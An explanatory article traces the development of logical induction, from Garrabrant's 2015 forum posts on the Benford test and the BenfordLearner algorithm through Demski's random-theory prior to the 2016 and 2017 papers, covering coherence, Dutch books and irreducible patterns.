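# Logical induction, from the Agent Foundations forum posts to the TARK 2017 paper

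## Why probability theory has no room for unproved mathematics

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted, and improve them as it keeps calculating. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016; the "long paper") gives the full account in about 130 pages. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017; the "TARK paper") is a 15-page version without proofs, which the same five authors presented at TARK, an academic conference on rationality and knowledge.

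The theory deals with logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from what one already accepts. Both papers open with two conjectures that had plenty of evidence but no proof. The first, the Riemann hypothesis, is an 1859 claim about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified his proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The second, the twin prime conjecture, says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. It was still open in September 2026, when Mackenzie (2026) reported a new record on a related problem in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*.

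In work published in 2014, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. When Garrabrant and colleagues saw this result, they were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, and they asked how large the increase should be. Under standard probability theory, it should be zero.

### A coin and a digit

The long paper distinguishes two ways of not knowing something. Suppose a person knows exactly which program a computer runs, but is unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss that nobody has seen. Thinking harder will not help her. She has to look at the coin and then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, to update her beliefs about the output.

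Now suppose that the program takes no input and computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd. She needs no further observation, because the definition of pi settles the digit and she could work it out with enough paper. Until she does, she is about as unsure as she was of the coin, and if she had to bet, she would sensibly put about 50% on "even" and about 10% on "it is a 7". These probabilities describe her uncertainty before she finishes the calculation. As *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) stresses, they do not refer to anything random.

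(An ordinary laptop finds this particular digit quickly. Other calculations would outlast any computer, and for those a guess made beforehand is all that anyone will ever have.)

### Sentences, theories and coherence

A few terms from logic help explain why the 10% is a problem. A *sentence* is a statement in a formal language with no blanks left to fill. For example, "x is prime" becomes a sentence when x is replaced with 7. A *theory* is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers whose axioms include x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) means "the number after y".

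A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If we write 1 as S(0) and 2 as S(S(0)), the second axiom turns S(0) + S(0) into S(S(0) + 0) and the first turns that into S(S(0)), which proves 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Inductive Coherence* that the step-by-step record of a program's run can also be converted into a proof. Since a program can compute any digit of pi, every true statement about a digit of pi is a theorem, whether or not anyone has written the proof down.

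A sentence is *independent* of a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. For example, a theory whose only axiom is "A or B" proves "A or B" and refutes "neither A nor B", but A is independent of it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that consistent theories like Peano arithmetic have independent sentences too.

*Coherence* means obeying the laws of probability across logically related sentences. The logician Haim Gaifman formalised the idea in 1964, and Garrabrant and colleagues put it in three conditions:

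1. Every provable sentence has probability 1.
2. Every disprovable sentence has probability 0.
3. For any sentences A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The tiny theory leaves three possibilities: both A and B hold, only A holds, or only B holds. If these have weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, then P(A) = 0.7, P(B) = 0.5 and P(A or B) = 1, which is coherent. Gaifman proved that every coherent assignment comes from weighting the consistent ways of settling every sentence the theory leaves open.

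Researchers who start from coherence can therefore assign probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 only to independent sentences, which the theory neither proves nor refutes. In the forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015), Garrabrant described this as changing the question, which was originally about sentences that have a proof or refutation nobody has found yet.

### As sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2

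Both papers illustrate the difficulty with the same short argument. Let D be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that D is true. In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. D is a theorem, so "if 1 + 1 = 2 then D" is also a theorem, even though the two statements have little to do with each other.

But when A implies B, coherence requires P(A) ≤ P(B). This follows from the three conditions. "A and not B" is disprovable, so its probability is 0, and the third condition then gives P(A) = P(A and B). The same condition gives P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A), which is at least P(A). If the digit is 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies D, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of D as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not 7, D is disprovable and has probability 0. A coherent reasoner therefore cannot assign D a probability of 10% in either case.

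The first condition alone would have forced D to probability 1, but the detour through 1 + 1 = 2 rules out an easy repair, which is to stop demanding certainty about every theorem and keep the rest of probability theory. Anyone who is sure of a single piece of school arithmetic and keeps the rule about implications must also be sure of every other theorem.

Let T be the twin prime conjecture and Z be Zhang's theorem. The probability of T given Z is P(T and Z) / P(Z). Since Z is a theorem, P(Z) = 1 and P(T and Z) = P(T), so conditioning on Z leaves the probability of T unchanged. Likewise, the Riemann hypothesis was already a theorem in 1859 in any theory strong enough for the 2026 proof, so a coherent reasoner would have been certain of it when Bernhard Riemann wrote it down.

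No computer program can be coherent about arithmetic. Suppose a program P outputs coherent probabilities. Then a programmer could write a program G that runs P on the sentence "G outputs 1", outputs 0 if the answer is above one half, and outputs 1 otherwise. (Programs can refer to their own code in this way.) If G outputs 0, the sentence is disprovable, so coherence requires probability 0, but P gave it more than one half. If G outputs 1, the sentence is provable, so coherence requires probability 1, but P gave it one half or less. *Inductive Coherence* therefore treats a coherent distribution as the state a reasoner might reach after thinking forever.

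### Is omniscience a fair ideal?

*Logical omniscience* is the assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write in the conference version of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* that almost all formal theories of intelligence suffer from it. The long paper traces recognition of the problem at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

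Some philosophers defend logical omniscience. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, reviewed the defences, most of which present it as an ideal that real people approach without reaching. One defence starts from the claim that a rational person accepts whatever follows from her beliefs by one simple step. Chains of simple steps reach every logical consequence, so a person who never failed at a simple step would be omniscient. The philosopher David Christensen supports this with the example of Kelly, a hiker who believes that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but does not conclude that she is in danger. Kelly has made a mistake in reasoning, and on this view an omniscient person is someone who makes no mistakes of that kind.

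Dogramaci replies that Kelly has, or should have, an interest in whether she is in danger. Nobody has to draw consequences they have no use for, and a long chain of deductions passes through many such consequences. He also asks whether it was irrational to doubt Fermat's last theorem before anyone had proved it, or to have different degrees of confidence in the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma before anyone had shown them to be equivalent. It is hard to answer yes, and even if the answer is yes, the ideal doesn't help someone who has to assign a probability to the digit this afternoon.

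Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, raises a different objection. A weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. He knew each move his opponent could make, and an explanation would contain no new information for him, but he had failed to combine what he knew. Schwarz concludes that the player failed to access information he already had, and doubts that it helps to give positive probability to an impossible situation in which the move was safe. Schwarz also warns against assuming that people store information as sentences. Logical induction assigns probabilities to sentences, so this objection seems to apply to it as a model of human chess players. The objection has less force against a theory about a program that takes in sentences and must output a number before a deadline.

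### Two bets

The classic argument that a rational person must be coherent is based on betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, writing in the 1930s and before, treated a probability as a betting price, so someone who gives a sentence 30% will buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to a reasoner, that together lose it money whatever happens. Incoherent prices make a Dutch book possible, so according to the argument, a rational person avoids them.

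Let N be the number whose digits are the first 1,000 digits of pi. A reasoner will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if N is divisible by 3 for 30 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if the digits of N add up to a multiple of 3 for 50 cents. It has not learned the school rule that these two statements are either both true or both false. A bookie who knows the rule buys the first ticket from the reasoner and sells it the second, making 20 cents whether or not N is divisible by 3.

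| The reasoner's gain or loss | N is divisible by 3 | N is not divisible by 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sells the first ticket for $0.30 | −$0.70 | +$0.30 |
| Buys the second ticket for $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The bookie needed only one extra logical fact. He does not know whether 3 divides N and has not added up any of its digits. With a stronger fact, he needs only one bet. If the digit of pi is a 7 and he has calculated it, he buys the 10-cent ticket on D and makes 90 cents in every logically possible case, because there is only one.

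Following the philosopher Ellery Eells, the TARK paper concludes that under de Finetti's rules a reasoner can protect itself from every Dutch book only by knowing every logical fact, so the argument for coherence is also an argument for logical omniscience. The standard is so demanding because the bookie may use any logical fact, including facts that would take longer than the age of the universe to work out. Philosophers since Good had proposed weaker forms of coherence, and Garrabrant and colleagues weaken it by limiting the bookie. They require only that no betting strategy computable in polynomial time should make unlimited profits at limited risk.

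*Polynomial time* means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers by the school method takes about 50², or 2,500, single-digit multiplications. Trying every combination on a lock with 50 dials takes up to 10⁵⁰ attempts, and each added dial multiplies that number by ten, so the search takes exponential time. The important case for logical induction is a list of sentences, one for each day n, that a program can write out in polynomial time. "The nth digit of pi is a 7" gives such a list. Proving or disproving a sentence can be far harder than writing it down, and Garrabrant and colleagues allow for lists on which the shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially.

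### Where the work appeared

MIRI dates its founding to 2000, when it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and took its present name in 2013. From then until 2018 its research concentrated on foundational mathematics that it considered relevant to making smarter-than-human AI safe. It now campaigns for a halt to AI development. On 18 March 2015 MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for technical discussion of those problems, to the public (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Many of its early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from the group blog Less Wrong (LaVictoire, *Welcome, new contributors!*, 2015). The AI Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018 (EA Forum, *AI Alignment Forum*). TARK, short for Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, is a conference that draws computer scientists,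 economists, philosophers, linguists and psychologists. The 2017 meeting in Liverpool received a record 91 submissions, of which the committee accepted 18 as talks and 19 as posters (Lang, *Proceedings Sixteenth Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge*, 2017).

The documents came out in this order:

- **May to August 2015:** Garrabrant's series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* on the forum, with posts dated from 31 May to 28 August.
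- **October 2015:** the preprint *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) had announced on 30 September. A conference version followed in July 2016.
- **April 2016:** two papers. *Inductive Coherence* is about recognising patterns in what is provable. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied how to predict expensive computations from the results of smaller ones.
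- **September 2016:** the long paper, *Logical Induction*, which its authors last revised in December 2020.
- **July 2017:** the TARK paper, on pages 221 to 235 of the proceedings.

The ideas arrived in a slightly different order. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant dates the decisive idea to a walk to work in February 2016, two months before the April papers.

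## The Benford test and the first algorithm to pass it

Garrabrant and Abram Demski, a researcher at the University of Southern California (USC), started a discussion group on logical uncertainty in Los Angeles almost two years before Garrabrant's walk to work. MIRI paid for the food at the group's session at a USC institute on 14 June 2014. The notice for that session, *Second MIRIxLosAngeles Meeting*, invited anyone who could follow MIRI's publications and excluded practical questions about speed.

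In August the two men visited MIRI, where they discussed the probability that a very late digit of a number is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant gave the Los Angeles group a project he called the Benford test. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction* he recalls about six months of failed attempts and then, in March 2015, an algorithm that passed but was "really hacky and ugly". He expected the write-up to be a chore, so he asked MIRI for a summer job to do it, and became a contractor there. A MIRI workshop in May had time set aside for writing forum posts, and the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* followed.

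### Questions that get harder

A program's guess about a single mathematical sentence is difficult to grade. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually settle any sentence that can be proved or disproved, but we can't judge its earlier guesses by its final probability of 0 or 1. Garrabrant's solution, in a passage that MIRI reprinted when it announced the preprint, was to ask harder questions as the program gets more time. For example, for each n, the program gets 2ⁿ steps to state a probability that a certain digit of pi is a 5, and the digit is so remote that no program could compute it in that many steps. The test is whether the program's answers approach 1/10 as n grows.

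Earlier work had followed the probability of one sentence as computing time increased. Garrabrant's approach follows a list of sentences and gives each a single quick answer. Garrabrant and colleagues explain the intuition in the conference version of the Benford paper. If sentences of some kind have turned out true 25% of the time, a quick answer to the next one should be close to 0.25.

### First digits of huge numbers

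Many naturally occurring collections of numbers follow Benford's law, under which the first digit is d with probability log10(1 + 1/d). The probability is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. A number begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log10(2), or about 0.301. Multiplying by 3 adds about 0.477 to the logarithm, and over many multiplications the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Six of the first 20 powers of 3 begin with 1.

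Ordinary powers of 3 would make a poor test because the same logarithm gives their first digit. The logarithm of 3¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 477.12, and the fractional part, 0.12, is below 0.301, so 3¹⁰⁰⁰ begins with 1. The test therefore needs exponents that are too large to compute with.

Garrabrant used Knuth's arrow notation, in which each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑¹k = 3ᵏ
- 3↑ⁿ1 = 3
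- 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1))

3↑¹3 is 27, and 3↑²3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3↑³3, is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know its first digit.

The Benford test uses a numbering of all the sentences in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let s(n) be the number of the sentence "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". A program M takes a number N and outputs M(N), its probability for sentence number N. M passes the test if it keeps to a time limit and M(s(n)) converges to log10(2), about 0.30103, as n goes to infinity.

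The time limit is a constant multiple of R(N) = T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N), where T can be any increasing function between N and 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k. This limit can be very large, since even k = 2 allows T(N) to be a tower of N threes. But k stays fixed while n grows, so the numbers in the questions eventually outgrow any limit of this kind.

A program that always prints 0.30103 passes the Benford test. Garrabrant and colleagues admit this and want a program that passes "in a natural way", by finding the frequency on its own. They therefore define a generalised test that covers every list of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin, whatever the bias, so no single hard-coded number can pass it.

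### Why the sequence changed

The version in the second post of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* used different numbers, the Ackermann numbers A(n) = n↑ⁿn. When n is a power of 10, A(n) is also a power of 10 and so begins with 1. The correct answer was therefore 1 for those values of n and log10(2) for all others. A later post in the series switched to 3↑ⁿ3 so that every question has the same reasonable answer. Garrabrant said that the change tidied the definitions without weakening the test, and that his algorithm would also pass the original test.

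He also changed what the program outputs. At first the program was randomized and printed a guess of 0 or 1 for each sentence. It had to print the first n guesses within 2ⁿ steps, and a late guess counted as a fair coin toss. In the later version, the program is deterministic and prints a probability.

One reader objected that A(n) is even whenever n is even, so the numbers have a pattern. Garrabrant replied that this pattern is in the last digit, while the test is about the first. Anyone who doubted that the first digits look random could substitute another sequence.

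### Why imitating Solomonoff induction fails

The obvious starting point was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting a sequence of bits. It considers every program that reproduces the bits seen so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts the next bit from their weighted outputs. Without a time limit, it would end up using the proof search, which is accurate but much too slow. In June 2015 Garrabrant described a version with limits in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. This version draws random programs, favouring short ones, until it finds one that quickly reproduces every answer known so far, then uses that program's output as its next guess.

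There was a good argument that this should work. Any program that handles the Benford sentences badly can be patched to output 1 with probability log10(2) on those sentences. The patched program does better on them and as well as before on everything else. Its advantage grows without bound as the sentences accumulate, so it should eventually outweigh the penalty for the extra code.

The flaw is that the method selects programs for getting *all* their answers right together. Garrabrant's cleanest example, in a July post of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, uses a bit f(n) that takes 2ⁿ steps to compute. To any faster program, f(n) looks like a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time. A machine E produces this sequence:

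- At each even position n, E outputs f(n).
- At each odd position 2k + 1, E outputs 1 if exactly one of f(2k + 1) and f(10ᵏ) is 1, and 0 otherwise.

A predictor that can run for about n² steps at position n should assign probability 1/3 to a 1 at even positions and 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 at odd positions.

At position 10ᵏ, a program has enough time to compute f(2k + 1), which it could not do at position 2k + 1. If f(2k + 1) = 0, E has the same output at both positions, so a program that repeats its old answer gets both right whenever the old answer was right. A program that guesses afresh, with the correct probability of 1/3, has to guess right both times, so its chance of a perfect record shrinks by a further factor of 1/3 or 2/3 each time this happens.

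Programs that repeat (or, when f(2k + 1) = 1, reverse) their old answers therefore come to dominate. The method's probability at these positions jumps between 4/9 and 5/9 instead of converging to 1/3. The old answer was an uninformed guess and is no evidence about f(10ᵏ), but the selection rule rewards consistency with it.

In the comments, Demski found a gap in the first counterexample, which involved Benford sentences and "if and only if" combinations of them. Garrabrant then narrowed the list to those two kinds of sentence, and Demski agreed that this version worked. Neither had a formal proof that the method fails on the list of all sentences, though Garrabrant suspected that any method that samples programs by their length and number of correct answers must fail.

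At first he tried to repair the approach. One proposal, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, was to combine only probabilities computed with equal resources, so that a program would not have to agree with its "past dumber self". Another, in *Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction (draft)*, was to grade programs only on questions spaced so widely that a program could compute the true answers to all the earlier ones before answering the next. The draft's author marked a step in its proof as wrong.

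### What counts as patternless

The algorithm that passed compares frequencies within classes of sentences and does not require perfect records. This required Garrabrant to define precisely a class in which no fast program can find a pattern. He called such a class an *irreducible pattern*.

Let S be an infinite set of sentence numbers. ZFC must prove or disprove every sentence in S, and some program must be able to recognise members of S within time T(N). Now let W be any other program, and use it to pick out part of S, namely those N in S that W accepts within time T(N). S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m ≥ 3 for which W picks out at least m sentences,

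|r(m, W) − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m

The terms have the following meanings:

- **r(m, W)** is the fraction of provable sentences among the first m that W picks out. The left side is therefore the gap between the observed frequency and p.
- **√m** reflects the ordinary behaviour of chance. *The Surprising Accuracy of Benford’s Law in Mathematics* (2019) describes the comparable case of first digits produced by a weighted nine-sided die. Over N throws, the count of each digit misses its expected value by roughly √N, so an error on the order of 10,000 would be unsurprising in a billion throws. Dividing by the number of throws turns an error of √N in the count into one of 1/√N in the frequency.
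- **√(log log m)** allows for rare large swings. If someone tosses a coin forever, the error will at some point exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√m. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem of probability, shows that this slowly growing factor is just enough to contain the swings.
- **K(W)** is the length of W in bits. A long program can contain a memorised list of true sentences and pick out only those, which would make even a fair coin look biased. Longer programs therefore get more leeway.
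- **c** covers bad luck early in the sequence. It has to be the same for every W and m.

With logarithms to base 2, the factor √(log log m)/√m is about 0.108 for 256 sentences and 0.0078 for 65,536, so the bound is loose at first and tightens as the number of sentences grows.

Garrabrant proved that if independent coin tosses with probability p decided which sentences in S were provable, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. The law of the iterated logarithm handles each program W separately, but there are infinitely many programs, and one of them might break the bound by chance. The proof groups the programs by length, each group containing those with at least L and fewer than 2L bits, where L is a power of 2. A group contains at most 4ᴸ programs, and each has at most an εᴸ chance of breaking the bound, where a large enough c makes ε arbitrarily small. The chance that any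 program in the group breaks the bound is then at most (4ε)ᴸ, and the sum of these chances over all the groups can also be made arbitrarily small.

### How BenfordLearner works

Garrabrant called the algorithm BenfordLearner in the forum series, and it appears as A_{L,T} in the papers. L is a proof search that accepts a sentence if ZFC proves it, rejects it if ZFC disproves it, and otherwise runs forever. As in everyday forecasting, the idea is to guess whether something is true by finding a class of similar cases and seeing how often they turned out true, but it is difficult to choose the class.

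Given N, the algorithm set out in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the candidate probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.
2. It lists every program shorter than log N bits that accepts N within time T(N). Each program stands for a class of sentences that includes sentence N.
3. For each pair of programs X and Y, it goes through the numbers from 1 to N that both accept. It runs L on each for T(N) steps, counts the proofs and disproofs, and stops at the first sentence that L cannot settle in time. Q is the number of sentences it has counted, and F is the fraction of them that L proved.
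4. For each candidate P, it gives the pair a score, which is the larger of K(X) and |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)).
5. For each P and Y, it keeps the lowest score that any X achieves. For each P, it then keeps the highest of these across all Y.
6. It outputs the P whose final score is lowest.

X defines a class of sentences, and the K(X) term in the score favours simple X. To test this class, Y selects part of it, and the score compares the frequency F in that part with P. The second half of the score is the irreducible-pattern bound rearranged. It is small if the gap between F and P is no larger than chance would produce, and large otherwise. A candidate P does well only if, for every Y, some short X gives a frequency close to P on the sentences that X and Y both accept.

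Stopping at the first unsettled sentence prevents a bias. Suppose the true sentences in a class have short proofs and the false ones have long disproofs. A count that skipped the unsettled sentences would find mostly true ones and overestimate their frequency. *Benford Test with Gaps*, a later post about lists that also contain undecidable sentences, gives this as the reason for the rule.

### An example with invented counts

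Suppose that only two programs accept sentence N. Program Z is 10 bits long and accepts a family of sentences of which L has settled 2³⁴ (about 17 billion), proving 30% and disproving the rest. Program V is 20 bits long and accepts a quarter of that family, and L has proved 50% of the sentences it has settled in that quarter. Should the probability of N be 0.30 or 0.50?

| Y | X | Settled sentences that both accept | Score of P = 0.30 | Score of P = 0.50 |
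| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z | Z | 2³⁴, 30% proved | 10 | 1,162 |
| Z | V | 2³², 50% proved | 586 | 20 |
| V | Z | 2³², 50% proved | 293 | 10 |
| V | V | 2³², 50% proved | 293 | 20 |

For P = 0.30, the better choice of X scores 10 when Y is Z. When Y is V, the better choice scores 293, because V selects billions of sentences with the wrong frequency. The final score is the higher of the two, 293. For P = 0.50, the scores are 20 and 10, so the final score is 20. The algorithm ranks 0.50 above 0.30 because 0.50 has the lower final score, and it has in effect moved to the narrower class.

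If 30% of the sentences in V's quarter had also been proved, P = 0.30 would have scored 10 and P = 0.50 would have scored 586. V would then have added complexity without picking out sentences with a different proved rate, and the broad class would have determined the answer.

In the first case, the algorithm outputs about 0.493 instead of exactly 0.50, because every candidate within about 0.007 of 0.50 also has a final score of 20 and the code keeps the first one it finds. This error shrinks as the counts grow.

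### Why it passes

Garrabrant published the proof on 6 July 2015 in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises S. The proof has two lemmas, which use Z in different positions.

Lemma 1 shows that the right answer always has a low score. Let P be the candidate just below p, and choose X = Z. Whatever Y is, the sentences that Z and Y both accept are a subset of S that a fast program picks out, so the bound keeps their frequency close to p. The score therefore stays below a constant C = K(Z) + c, however large N becomes.

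Lemma 2 shows that wrong answers eventually have high scores. Suppose P differs from p by at least some fixed amount ε, and choose Y = Z. Any X longer than C bits scores more than C from its length alone, which leaves finitely many programs to check. For each of these, the frequency F among the sentences that X and Z both accept approaches p, so the gap between F and P stays close to ε or larger. The score multiplies this gap by √Q/√(log log Q), which grows without limit because Q does. Q grows because ZFC settles every sentence in S and the proof search gets more time as N increases. Once N is large enough, every X scores at least C.

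The main theorem follows. For large enough N in S, some candidate scores below C and every candidate at least ε away from p scores C or more, so the output lies within ε of p. Since this holds for every ε, the outputs converge to p, and BenfordLearner passes the generalised test.

The algorithm has four nested loops of about N steps each, hence the N⁴ in its time limit. Even with T(N) = N, the smallest permitted, N = 1,000 would take on the order of 10¹⁶ steps. The theorem also does not show how soon the answers become good. The first two Benford numbers, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, do not begin with 1. The algorithm stops counting at the first unsettled sentence, so until L settles the first digit of 3↑³3, the Benford sentences provide only two data points, both false.

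### From forum posts to a conference paper

The October 2015 preprint turned the posts into a conventional paper. It replaced "runs quickly" with the exact limit R(N), kept the algorithm and both lemmas, and left out the failed Solomonoff approach. Of its six authors, Garrabrant, Siddharth Bhaskar and Evan Lloyd were at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Demski was at USC. Garrabrant and Demski also listed MIRI as an affiliation, while Joanna Garrabrant and George Koleszarik listed none.

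Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, of MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, joined them for the conference version, which they presented at the Artificial General Intelligence conference in New York in July 2016. For this version, Garrabrant and colleagues lengthened the introduction and added a survey of related work. They suggest that good guesses about a program's output, made before running it, could help with planning and automatic programming, though they say they do not intend their algorithm for direct use in an AI system. To save space, they dropped the proofs that a real coin passes and that the code computes the score it should, and referred readers to the preprint for both. They also removed the preprint's closing questions.

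In November 2015, Garrabrant presented a much cleaner algorithm at a seminar in Berkeley. It was based on "sleeping experts", a machine learning technique in which a hypothesis need not make a prediction every day. The conference paper still used the original algorithm.

### Another route to the same test

Vanessa Kosoy commented that Garrabrant's definition of an irreducible pattern had a natural counterpart in average-case complexity, the study of how hard problems are on typical inputs. Kosoy (2015) worked this out at the end of August in *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test*. An optimal predictor scheme is an efficient method of estimating a function f, such that no other efficient method has an average squared error lower by more than a negligible amount.

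Kosoy calls f irreducible with expectation α if no efficient program can select inputs on which f differs noticeably from α on average. More exactly, for every efficient program A that outputs 1 to select an input and 0 to skip it, the average of (f − α) · A must be negligible. She proved that f is irreducible exactly when the constant answer α is an optimal predictor. Any other optimal predictor then differs from α only negligibly on average.

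Kosoy also showed that Garrabrant's patterns satisfy her condition after some adjustments. *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* replaces provability with an arbitrary function, uses a family of time limits instead of one, and lets the selecting program toss coins. The result suggests that passing such a test is a general feature of good efficient prediction and does not depend on BenfordLearner's peculiar scoring rule. But it is weaker in one respect, because Kosoy's bound is on an average and so permits bad answers on rare inputs. BenfordLearner's answers converge along every irreducible pattern, so only finitely many can be off by more than a given amount.

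### What the algorithm leaves open

Nobody has proved that the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues assume it, and they also assume that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 follow Benford's law. They consider the second assumption likely and not very important, since another fast-growing sequence could replace 3↑ⁿ3. The first is harder to avoid, because a proof would have to rule out every fast shortcut to these digits, including shortcuts nobody has thought of. They therefore proved only that BenfordLearner passes the Benford test if the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern with probability log10(2). Garrabrant and colleagues later proved a theorem about logical inductors and pseudorandom sequences, which also assumes that the sequences are pseudorandom.

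Garrabrant's own list of "ugly things" about the test includes the rule that the program assigns a probability to only one sentence each day. Sentence N gets its probability when the program runs on N, and the program never revises it. To check whether the program settles on a probability for a particular sentence ψ, the preprint uses double negation. "Not not ψ", "not not not not ψ", and so on are different sentences with the same meaning as ψ, so one can follow the program's answers along this endless list.

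If ZFC proves ψ, it proves everything on the list, so the list is an irreducible pattern with probability 1 and BenfordLearner's answers converge to 1. If ZFC disproves ψ, the answers converge to 0. If ψ is independent of ZFC, the list is not an irreducible pattern and the theorem does not apply. Garrabrant wrote in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* that it was unclear whether the answers would converge in that case.

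Some earlier algorithms, including one of Demski's from 2012, converged to coherent probabilities for all sentences but were not guaranteed to do well on the Benford test. Garrabrant and colleagues end their preprint by asking whether a single algorithm could pass the generalised test and also converge to a probability for every sentence, and whether those final probabilities could be coherent.

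## Coherence in the limit, and the attempt to have both

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), two years before Garrabrant proposed the Benford test, Demski gave a way to assign every sentence a probability that eventually settles on a final value, with all the final values coherent. He was looking for a *prior* over mathematical theories, meaning the probabilities a reasoner starts with before it sees any evidence. He proposed building a theory at random and defining a sentence's probability as the chance that the sentence ends up in the theory.

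### Building a theory at random

The process has four steps:

1. Start with the axioms, if there are any.
2. Draw a random sentence. A simple grammar picks one symbol after another by chance, so short sentences come up more often than long ones.
3. Throw the sentence away if it contradicts the axioms and the sentences kept so far. Otherwise keep it.
4. Go back to step 2, and never stop.

Suppose the only sentences in the draw are A, "not A", B and "not B", each equally likely, and the only axiom is "A or B". If the first draw is "not A", the process cannot keep "not B", so it ends with B. Similarly, if the first draw is "not B", it ends with A. If the first draw is A, B and "not B" are still equally likely, and the same is true of A and "not A" if the first draw is B. P(A) is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8, and so is P(B). A and B both hold with probability 1/4, so P(A or B) = 5/8 + 5/8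 − 1/4 = 1, as coherence requires.

The general argument is similar. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent collection, so the process keeps it as soon as it comes up, and over infinitely many draws it is certain to come up. The process never keeps a disprovable sentence. For any other sentence, it eventually keeps either the sentence or its negation. In the limit, each run therefore settles every sentence consistently, and probabilities that come from weighting the possible outcomes are coherent.

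No computer can carry out step 3, because no program can decide in general whether a collection of sentences is consistent. But every contradiction has a finite proof. Demski's program estimates P(A) by building one theory after another, finishing each one when it has kept A or "not A". It spends slightly longer looking for contradictions with each new theory. It therefore misses any given contradiction only in the early rounds, so the fraction of theories that contain A approaches P(A).

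### Garrabrant's first proposal

In 2013 Garrabrant had a different procedure, which looked for sets of sentences whose probabilities should sum to 1 but did not, and adjusted the probabilities to correct this. When he described it to Demski that December, Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to his own. Garrabrant came to agree, and in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* he calls Demski's proposal the better one. Their Los Angeles group started in April 2014 mainly to study Garrabrant's procedure.

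He never proved that the procedure converges, but he conjectured a limit, apparently the distribution in *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*. That distribution is the solution to a game in which the reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence and an adversary then chooses a consistent set of truth values for them. For each sentence, the reasoner scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the chosen truth value, with longer sentences counting for less. A reasoner who gives every sentence probability one half scores −1 whatever the adversary chooses. Garrabrant proved that exactly one assignment of probabilities maximizes the worst possible score, and that this assignment is coherent.

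The two men gave up on the proposal when they noticed that learning "A implies B" could drastically lower the probability of B. "A implies B" follows from B, and learning a consequence of B should never make B less probable.

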